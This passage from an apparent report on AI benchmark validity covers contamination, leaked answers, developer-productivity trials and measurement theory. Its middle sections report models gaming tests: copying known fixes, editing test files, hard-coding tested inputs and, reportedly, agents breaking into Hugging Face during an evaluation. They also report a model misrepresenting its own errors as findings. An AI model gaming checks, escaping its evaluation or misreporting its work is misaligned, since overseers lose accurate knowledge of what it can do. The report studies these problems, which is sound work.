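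The other rows support that caution. Icecuber dropped the most, but it is a search program, not a language model, so it can't have picked up the answers from web text. Its developer may have tuned it to the public puzzles, or the hidden puzzles may have been harder. GPT-4o alone lost four points, while Greenblatt's program, which has GPT-4o write and improve many small Python programs for each puzzle, gained one. If GPT-4o had simply memorised the public answers, Greenblatt's program would probably have done better on the public puzzles too.

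ARC Prize now allows for differences in difficulty. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* has a separate rule for each version of the test when the foundation checks an outside developer's entry:

| Version | Which puzzles are harder | Largest gap it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Semi-private | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About equal | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Public | 15 points |

A model that scores eight points higher on the public set would pass the check on ARC-AGI-1 and fail it on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, a model with no contamination or cheating should score higher on the hidden games than on the public ones, so equal scores could be a warning sign.

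The foundation also tracks the gap over time. If hidden tasks leak, models should improve on them faster, and the gap should narrow. This signal is weak on a nearly saturated test such as ARC-AGI-2, because two scores near 100% are close together whether or not tasks have leaked.

A model can overfit to a benchmark even when the gap between its public and hidden scores is small. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues argue that models are overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without seeing the hidden puzzles. The public and hidden puzzles have the same format and a similar style, so practice on many public puzzles also prepares a model for the hidden ones. That practice would raise both scores, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the overfitting.

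Chollet and colleagues draw their evidence from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test sends puzzles as grids of numbers and mentions neither ARC nor colours, but the model described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC normally uses for those numbers. It had therefore probably seen a lot of ARC data. They can't tell whether Google trained on such data deliberately or how much it helped. Knowing the colours doesn't solve a puzzle, so the example is good evidence that the model knew the format but no evidence that the hidden answers leaked. Chollet and colleagues do acknowledge that the semi-private puzzles could have leaked.

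### Humanity's Last Exam with web search

When a model can search the web during a test, investigators can measure contamination more directly because its search log lists the pages it found. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three of Perplexity's search agents on all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the exam with its answers on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. In one case, an agent replaced its wrong answer with the official one.

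The agents did better on these questions than on the rest, but the questions might also have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole exam is small:

```
share of questions × loss of accuracy = 0.034 × 15 points
                                      = 0.5 points
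```

Half a point could change the order of two closely ranked models, but it couldn't explain why tools raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17 points. The estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out answers on other websites, such as papers and blogs that discuss the exam. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before the exam's release, scores fell further, particularly for the most thorough agent, though the filter may also have removed useful pages unrelated to the exam. Search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never opened a Hugging Face page, so the 3.4% may not apply to those vendors' scores.

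Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for answers on any website. They tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions, including 149 from Humanity's Last Exam. For three of the 149, the agent found a page with both the question and its answer, and it got all three right.

The agent answered 23 of these questions correctly without web search and 37 with it. The three leaked answers can account for at most three of the 14 additional correct answers, or 2 percentage points. Most of the gain from searching therefore seems real, though the method for detecting leaks could have missed some. In a check on another medical test, the method found 83% of the leaks that people had identified.

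Wang and colleagues give a higher estimate, that contamination can inflate scores on this part of the exam by up to 4%. That matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the questions where its searches turned up no sign of a benchmark (20.8%). But the second score covers only some of the questions, so part of the difference may come from difficulty. On two of the other medical tests, the agent did worse on questions where benchmark pages appeared in its search results.

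Older tests leak far more. On MedMCQA, a large set of questions from medical entrance exams, the agent found the answers to about 24% of the questions. On MedQA, another medical test, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions. But it scored 97% without web search, so finding those answers raised its score by only two points, to 99%.

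A vendor can reduce the problem by blocking websites that discuss the exam, as Anthropic did for its scores with tools. Zoom adds a badge on its leaderboard to agents whose developers mention some form of filtering. The badge is helpful, but it doesn't show how well the filtering worked.

### Copied fixes on coding tests

Copying has a much larger effect on coding tests that use old bugs. Developers have already fixed these bugs, so the solution is often on the web and sometimes in the project's own history, which may come with the task.

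For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used an AI agent to examine the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Jain reports that the model retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs, usually from the public web and less often from the project's history. The auditing agent didn't know which runs had passed, so the outcome couldn't influence its verdicts.

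Jain then removed the project history and blocked nearly all internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. A reader who knew only the 63% might have expected a much larger drop:

```
tasks passed with a retrieved fix = 0.63 × 87.1 = 54.9 in every 100
loss after sealing the test       = 87.1 − 73.0 = 14.1 in every 100
share that the model lost         = 14.1 / 54.9 = 26%
```

If the whole loss came from tasks where the model had copied, the model could still solve about three-quarters of those tasks on its own. The share of copied answers is therefore a poor estimate of how inflated a score is.

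Cursor also tested models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar test with projects in several programming languages. The differences between models are large enough to change their ranking.

| Model | Open test | Sealed test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | −9.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | −4.3 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | −7.5 points |
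| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | −3.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | −0.3 points |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by nearly 15 points on the open test but by only six on the sealed test, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two models disappears. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, falls from third place to last in this table. It lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, more than any other model Jain reports, so Cursor published a result that hurt its own product.

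Sealing a test also blocks legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, which could account for part of the losses. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on both tests, so this effect can't be large for every model. The instructions also matter, since Jain saw more attempts to find the fix when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. His copies of the tasks also predated a repair that removed later fixes from SWE-bench's project histories, so a vendor that used newer copies could have a less inflated score.

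### Reward hacking from one model to the next

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks. They all work for Scale AI, which maintains SWE-bench Pro, so they were looking for faults in their own company's product.

Luo and colleagues used a program to flag suspicious actions in each run, then a language model to judge whether the agent had earned its pass. A second model generated arguments for the opposite verdict, and a third settled disagreements. The team confirmed reward hacking only if the record showed how the agent did it, that the agent acted on purpose, and that the action affected the grade or was meant to.

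The table gives the share of passed tasks with confirmed reward hacking. For each benchmark, Luo and colleagues compared models from the same company, mostly on tasks that all those models had passed.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% (12 of 49) | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% (36 of 49) | 1% (1 of 67) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% (4 of 36) | 3% (2 of 67) |
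| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2% (2 of 104) | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% (71 of 104) | 13% (10 of 78) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% (0 of 96) | 0% (0 of 68) |

Reward hacking on SWE-bench Pro rose steeply until the summer of 2026 and then fell with Fable 5.1 and Astra. The rise for Claude may be even steeper than it looks, because Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and a single pass by cheating counted against it, while Fable 5 had only one attempt.

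The fall is harder to interpret because Luo and colleagues didn't give all models the same access to the web and the project history. The newest models may have had fewer chances to copy. The researchers don't attribute the fall to better training.

A model that cheats can outscore one that solves more tasks legitimately. On a sample of 70 SWE-bench Pro tasks, Fable 5 passed 52 and Fable 5.1 passed 36, an apparent drop of 23 percentage points. But Fable 5 hacked 39 of its passes and Fable 5.1 hacked only four. Excluding those leaves Fable 5 with 13 passes and Fable 5.1 with 32. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 82 of 89 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 72, but after subtracting Sol's 11 hacked passes, Astra leads by one. Subtracting every hacked pass is too strict, since the older models could have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

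The verdicts depend heavily on AI judges. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed on 31 of them when they had to choose between an honest pass, an unearned pass and reward hacking. The AI judges matched their verdict in all 31 cases, but these were probably the clearer ones.

Terminal-Bench had far fewer cases than SWE-bench Pro, probably because its tasks don't usually come with a project history that contains the answer. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) supports this with a check of eight Terminal-Bench 2 entries. Of the 142 successful runs it replayed, four (2.8%) were hacks. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be from about 1% to 7%. Removing that many passes would lower a score of 80% by one to six points, enough to reorder close competitors but not to move a leader to the bottom.

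The same study tested how easily agents could cheat on newer benchmarks. It found a working hack for two of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and for 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2. The second result is surprising because the subtitle of *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes the benchmark as cleaner and harder to game. One hack was a program that worked only for the 16 inputs the tests checked. These results don't show that any model used a hack to get its published score.

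The US government's CAISI found much less cheating in 2025. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 passed two by reading newer versions of the code, and o4-mini passed five with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug. CAISI found no successful cheating by GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 on that benchmark. Attempts were much more common than successes. For example, some models edited the test files, but the grader restored the original files before it ran them. CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases.

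These rates aren't directly comparable, because the investigators count different things. Luo and colleagues require evidence that the agent acted on purpose. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, doesn't limit cheating to cases where a model breaks an explicit rule. This broader definition suits a reader who wants to know whether a score is accurate, since a copied answer inflates the score whether or not the model cheated on purpose. NIST also describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic changed coding tasks so that no honest solution could pass. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

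In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation went outside the test and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them.

Closing one loophole doesn't always make a test secure. In one SWE-bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked the route to a hidden test file, and repeating the original hack no longer worked. But in one of seven new attempts, the agent found another copy of the file. After the researchers removed that copy, the agent didn't reach the file in any new attempt, and it solved the task once without cheating. Maintainers therefore have to test a repaired task with new attempts as well as replay the old hack.

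### Cheating by submitters on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench published its stricter leaderboard rules after several problems with agents from small companies:

- One company changed the time limits in an early submission and said it hadn't known that this was forbidden. It later stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. The maintainers removed the entry, and the company apologised publicly.
- Another company's agent brought the test files for each task with it. The company called this an accident, and the maintainers removed the result but invited it to submit again.
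- A third company's agent downloaded solutions from the internet into the notes that it prepared before starting work. The maintainers changed the scores for those trials to zero.

None of these cases involved the developer of a leading model. They show that cheating on a public leaderboard is possible and that other users can catch it, but not how common it is.

The rules distinguish reward hacking by the model from cheating by the submitter. An agent that reward hacks loses only the affected trial, but it loses the whole entry if the submitter cheats by altering the benchmark to gain an advantage or by giving the agent information about specific tasks. The maintainers then decide case by case whether the company may submit again. Submitters can dispute the AI judge's findings, and the maintainers promised to release the judge's code so companies could check their runs before uploading them.

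Run records are better at detecting cheating by models than by submitters. A record will usually show an agent downloading a solution, but submitters produce the records, and someone willing to hide solutions in an agent could also alter a record. The maintainers prevented such alterations in version 2.1 by running the tests themselves.

Terminal-Bench introduced a separate container for grading in version 3.0 to keep agents from reading or changing the test script. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* tested this protection on version 4.1 by asking agents to attack the grading system. Apart from one loophole involving Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, none of the attacks worked. The container doesn't stop an agent from copying a solution from the web, so the maintainers still rely on instructing agents not to look for one.

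These protections apply to the official leaderboard. When a vendor runs Terminal-Bench itself for a launch table, nobody requires it to publish run records or search them for reward hacking.

Some vendors check for cheating themselves. Poolside, which develops coding models, found that the official versions of all four agentic benchmarks it used allowed some form of hacking. According to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), it removed the leaked project histories, sent its fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers, and had an AI judge and human reviewers check its own runs. It found no significant reward hacking in the runs behind its published scores.

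That is better evidence than a score alone, although outsiders would need the run records to confirm it. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how removing the project history exposed further hacks, some of which the company couldn't prevent by repairing the benchmark. An agent with a terminal and web search has too many routes to an answer for a tester to block them all, so the result also depends on whether the model recognizes cheating and avoids it.

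## Comparisons with real work: what a high score predicts

A model can pass a sound benchmark task without cheating and still produce work that an employer would send back. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

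A result like this could mean that benchmark scores overstate how useful models are, or that they rank models in the wrong order. Overstatement matters to an employer who wants to hand a job over to AI, but one who has already decided to use AI mainly needs the ranking to be right. Epoch's November finding is evidence of overstatement only, because six models can all fall short of a standard and still rank as the index predicts.

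### Epoch's own work

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round in October with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. The six models each got their own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new hire would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help. People graded the results by hand, according to *Kelly Hong*, Epoch AI's profile of the lead researcher.

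The graders in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used a list of requirements that an employee's work would also have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model. At 65%, a person still has to find and fix the mistakes, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

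The missing 35% also tends to be the harder part. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's charts and still designed one too cluttered to read easily. Both models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, which is also the easiest kind to grade in a benchmark.

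The models ranked roughly as their index scores would predict. In October, Astra scored 169 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 166, and they were about level on Epoch's tasks. Eleven tasks are too few to reveal a small difference between the leaders, so the tie doesn't show that the index was wrong about them. Models with downloadable weights struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

Epoch wrote and graded the tasks, and other employers may have lower standards or different work. The one-attempt rule is also harsher than most jobs, where a new hire can ask questions and revise a draft.

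Some progress has carried over into Epoch's daily work. In February, a researcher there tried to automate his own job, and the AI agents failed every task. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* recommends repeating such trials regularly to track progress. By October, Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping the task lowers the average score, so the models can do slightly more for Epoch than the 65% suggests.

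### Private company code

Real-SWE tests coding agents on software that companies use but have never published, so a model is very unlikely to have memorised the solutions. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from code that the company licensed from other businesses. One of those businesses runs an events app with more than 200,000 users.

In a sample task, a billing service has been issuing invoices without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the program has to report the problem and still issue the invoice. The instructions describe the result the company wants, and the agent has to work out how to produce it by studying the code and the connected services.

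Specific Labs ran eight models, mostly in their developers' own harnesses, eight times on each task. Six of them also have scores on at least one of two public coding tests, from vendors' launch documents or official leaderboards:

| Model | Real-SWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38.8% | 55.8% | 67.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.8% | 57.9% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31.2% | 19.1% | 73.7% |
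| Grok 4.6 | 23.8% | 20.3% | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 23.8% | – | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.2% | 37.3% | 72.7% |

Muse Spark ranks first on DeepSWE and Fable 5.1 ranks last, but Fable 5.1 scores well above Muse Spark on Real-SWE. For the five models tested on both, the rank correlation between DeepSWE and Real-SWE is −0.3. The correlation between Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Real-SWE is 0.5.

These figures come from ten tasks, which are too few to show that benchmarks rank models wrongly. Fable 5.1 solved 31 of its 80 trials and Astra solved 27. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 12 more trials than GPT-5.6 Sol, a lead that could come from just two tasks that Gemini usually solved and Sol usually failed. Fable 5.1's score would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points if all 80 trials were independent, but about 30 if it solved each task either every time or never.

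Epoch's results for software alone do match the order of the top two models on Real-SWE. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on the software benchmarks. A buyer choosing a model for programming would have done better to use the software score, though Real-SWE is too small to confirm this.

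The low scores are also weak evidence that scores on other benchmarks are inflated. Real-SWE's tasks may simply be harder, and outsiders can't check its graders without access to the private code. Specific Labs also has a commercial interest in low scores for leading models, because they help it argue that tests built from the kind of company code it licenses are more realistic than tests written by experts.

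### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

METR isolated one difference between a benchmark and real work by keeping the tasks the same and changing only how solutions were judged. On SWE-bench Verified, a fix counts as correct if it passes the tests. Project maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break anything else.

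For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. ("PRs" are pull requests, or proposed changes.) The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human-written ones.

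METR used that 68% to adjust for how strict and inconsistent the reviewers were:

```
adjusted merge rate = share of AI patches approved / share of human patches approved
50%                 = 34% / 68%
```

After this adjustment, the models' merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Even with the adjustment, around half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged as they stood, so a reader who takes a score of 60% to mean that a model could finish 60% of a project's repairs expects far too much.

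Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug. The last group is the most serious, because the tests had accepted fixes that didn't work.

The study also shows how a benchmark can exaggerate the progress from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 51 patches that passed the tests and Claude Opus 4 produced 60, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly rose. Opus 4 mostly replaced failing patches with ones that worked but weren't good enough to merge. GPT-5 produced 61 passing patches, although its code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'.

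METR doesn't conclude that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. It found only weak signs that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, and those signs nearly disappeared when it counted only models that were the best of their time. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24 points may not apply to current models. The models also had no chance to respond to a review, as a human developer would. METR expects that better prompts could fix many of the style problems.

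Cognition's FrontierCode includes the maintainer's standard in its score, so Fable 5.1 lost points for unrequested edits. A test that checked only the program's behaviour would probably not have penalised them.

This kind of grading separates models that score about the same on an older test. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 were almost tied on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* reprints Anthropic's figures for the hardest FrontierCode tasks, on which Fable 5 scored 29.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%. An independent run would be stronger evidence, because Anthropic reported these figures and its own model came out far ahead.

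### Freelance projects

The same three models have independent results on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | FrontierCode, hardest tasks | Remote Labor Index |
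|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 29.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 13.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 5.7% | 6.3% |

Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many freelance projects as GPT-5.5, although the two models have similar scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Part of Fable 5's lead could come from its larger budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, although its tokens also cost more. Most of the projects also aren't coding jobs, so Terminal-Bench isn't a direct test of them.

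The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score on the index rose from 2.5% at the index's release to 15.8% in under eight months. Models that improved on benchmarks therefore also got better at paid work, though some of the rise comes from a better set-up, which now includes a second agent that criticises the work and asks for revisions.

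The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent until its verdicts matched the human success rate on four earlier models, then had it judge two new ones:

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge overstated success by a factor of two to three, but its ranking of all the models correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking. It was therefore much more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how much work they could do.

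One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why the scores were too high. A client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice the flaws, and AI agents are still weak at using such programs.

Rankings are less dependable when the leaders are close together. In Artificial Analysis's runs of Terminal-Bench 4.0, Gemini 4 Carbon is about one point ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra leads Carbon by 19.3% to 10.9% on GDPx, a set of 206 difficult tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. GDPx is also a benchmark, so it can't settle which model does better at work, but it shows that two models nearly tied on one test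 can be far apart on another.

The overall GDPx score has the same weakness. Kan and colleagues rank Astra first but call it bad at software engineering, so a software company that relied on the overall ranking could choose the wrong model. Refusals also lower Astra's and Fable 5.2's scores in biology and cybersecurity, but this matters only to customers who need that kind of work.

### Developer speed with AI tools

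Most people use these models as assistants, and a model that can't finish a job alone may still save them time. METR tested this in early 2025 by randomly deciding whether experienced developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI. Leading models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

A follow-up that began in August 2025 covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these estimates:

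| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original group, follow-up | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, follow-up | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The slowdown seems to have turned into a speed-up as the tools improved, but both new intervals include zero. METR considers the follow-up unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some stayed out of the study. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to keep enthusiastic AI users in the study.

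A separate analysis of the data fits that explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers held back mostly such tasks, the overall figure is too low.

METR's newest experiment, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

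Terminal-Bench 2.1 also ranked Fable 5 above Opus 4.6, with scores of 83.1% and 70.1% in Claude Code. But the 13-point difference did not indicate that people would work almost twice as fast with Fable 5. The pilot covered only one task, though, and a script's running time is as easy to measure as a benchmark score. The gain could be much smaller on work such as designing an experiment, where Epoch found the models weakest.

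## Measurement theory: why capability is hard to measure

Claude Fable 5 scored higher on Terminal-Bench than Claude Opus 4.6, and people who used it worked faster. Both results are evidence that it is more capable, but neither measures capability directly. Researchers have to infer a model's capability from its performance, much as psychologists infer intelligence from answers to test questions.

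Psychologists have argued about that inference for more than a century. AI researchers have only recently begun to borrow their methods, and many consider the problem unsettled. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that some speak of an "evaluation crisis". Models beat the average person on many tests, yet a trivial change, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, can shift their scores drastically. In more restrained terms, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that the US standards agency NIST opened for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

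### Reliability and construct validity

A test is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated. Its construct validity is how well it measures the ability people use it to measure. A reliable test can still lack construct validity.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an airline booking benchmark on which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. This can happen when the right response to a request is to change nothing, for example because a passenger wants a refund that the airline's rules forbid. A do-nothing agent would score 38% every time, whoever ran the test, so its score is perfectly reliable but doesn't measure skill at booking flights.

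Agreement between testers therefore proves less than it seems to. OpenAI's score for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was almost the same as the maintainers', which is good evidence that the number is accurate. It is no evidence that the 66 tasks represent agentic coding. For that, a tester needs other kinds of evidence, which Caban takes from the theory of psychological testing:

| Evidence | Question for a coding benchmark |
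|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks cover the whole range of coding work? |
| Criterion | Does the score predict how well the model does in a real job? |
| Convergent | Does the score agree with other coding tests? |
| Discriminant | Does it agree less with tests of other abilities? |

AI benchmarks have fairly strong convergent evidence but weak discriminant evidence. Epoch AI calculated how closely benchmarks agree in ranking models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A coding test therefore agrees with a mathematics test almost as well as with another coding test. Either the models have one broad ability that helps with everything, or coding tests measure a good deal besides coding.

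Benchmarks rank models similarly partly because of which models are compared. Almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, so benchmark rankings agree more when the models span many years than when they are only the ones a customer is choosing between today.

Reliability can also describe an agent, which is reliable if it succeeds at the same task every time. An average score doesn't show this consistency. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed NIST to research on it. DeepSWE-preview, for instance, solved less than half as many tasks on all five attempts as it did on an average attempt. The test itself would still be reliable if repeating the whole experiment gave the same result.

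### From a score to a capability

The main argument against reading a score as a capability has three premises:

- A score describes how one model, in one harness and with one budget, did on a sample of tasks.
- A capability is what the model could do under good conditions.
- Testers have no agreed rule for what counts as good conditions.

It follows, according to the argument, that a score does not fix a capability.

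A benchmark score almost certainly reflects the whole test set-up as well as the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the same ARC-AGI-3 games, depending on the harness. On simpler tests, though, the set-up may hardly matter. Epoch AI compared four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond and found three different prompts and three default temperatures, ranging from 0 to 1. Vendors' scores on this test still match those of independent testers.

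The definition of capability is more open to dispute, because it could mean what a model can do or what it usually does. Buchanan and colleagues' experiment with time limits is a good reason to prefer the first definition. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in one harness than in another until they gave it more time, and it would be odd to say that the model had lost and then regained the ability to solve those tasks. A government worried about hacking also needs to know what a determined user could get a model to do, although a customer who wants to automate invoices may care more about what it usually does.

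If capability means what a model could do, a failure never quite proves that the model lacks an ability. For example, one ARC-AGI-3 game had seemed beyond GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model finished it once it could keep its reasoning. A success is more informative, provided the model didn't cheat, remember the answer or get lucky. An honest score is therefore better evidence of the least a model can do than of the most.

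Official guidance supports the premise that testers have no agreed rule. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document for automated tests. It doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also excludes agentic tests, because the design of the harness and the test environment raises further questions, and refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft. Readers need guidance on both interpretation and agentic tests to understand what a Terminal-Bench score means.

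Individual benchmarks set their own rules. Terminal-Bench's maintainers chose time limits for version 4.0 loose enough not to affect scores, and ARC Prize publishes its test conditions. The disagreement is mostly about which of these rules, if any, should define a model's ability in general.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that different reasonable conditions produce different scores. If all reasonable conditions gave Astra about 58% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, nobody would need a rule for choosing among them. The argument is therefore strong for ARC-AGI-3, where conditions affect scores a lot, and weak for GPQA Diamond, where they have little effect. Even when conditions matter, two models can still be compared under the same conditions, though different conditions might reverse their order.

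### Scoring the model or the product

Much of the dispute over good test conditions is about the harness, the software around the model. Testers who want to isolate the model run every model in the same harness. If each model ran in its own, a high score might be due to the harness, and a vendor could keep adjusting it until the score rose. Epoch AI considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually good enough for comparing models, but it thinks testers have to use leading products such as Claude Code to find out the most that current AI can do.

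One argument for using vendors' harnesses is that customers use them. A score from software the company won't install is of little use to an employee who will work with Astra in Codex. A common harness may also put one model at a disadvantage by lacking a feature that it depends on and another doesn't. Epoch AI finds that the harness matters most for weaker models, so a bare one could exaggerate the gap between their scores and those of the leading models.

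A model doesn't always score higher in its vendor's own harness. On LibraryDesignBench, which tests how well agents design software libraries for other agents, Snorkel AI lists Astra at 45.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 44.1% in Codex, the vendor's harness. The one-point difference could easily be chance, but the result shows that "good conditions" can't simply mean the vendor's software.

Tables that mix the two approaches are the hardest to interpret. On one results page for Terminal-Bench 3.0, Claude Opus 5 scores 42.7% in mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 34.6% in Codex, and Claude Fable 5 scores 34.1% in Claude Code. Opus 5's eight-point lead could come from the model, the harness or both.

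Which score to use depends on the decision. A company learns more from scores in the common harness if it plans to build its own software around a model, and from scores in the vendor's harness if it plans to buy the finished product. A government assessing the risk of cyberattacks should look at the highest legitimate score in any harness, since an attacker can use any harness.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

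Epoch AI tries to reduce dependence on any single test by combining many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, the method from exam research that CAISI applied to DeepSeek's model. Epoch AI uses it to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, much as schools can use it to compare students who took different exams.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

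```
expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))
```

*C* is the model's capability, which is the index value. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, can still have very different slopes:

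| Model's index value | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

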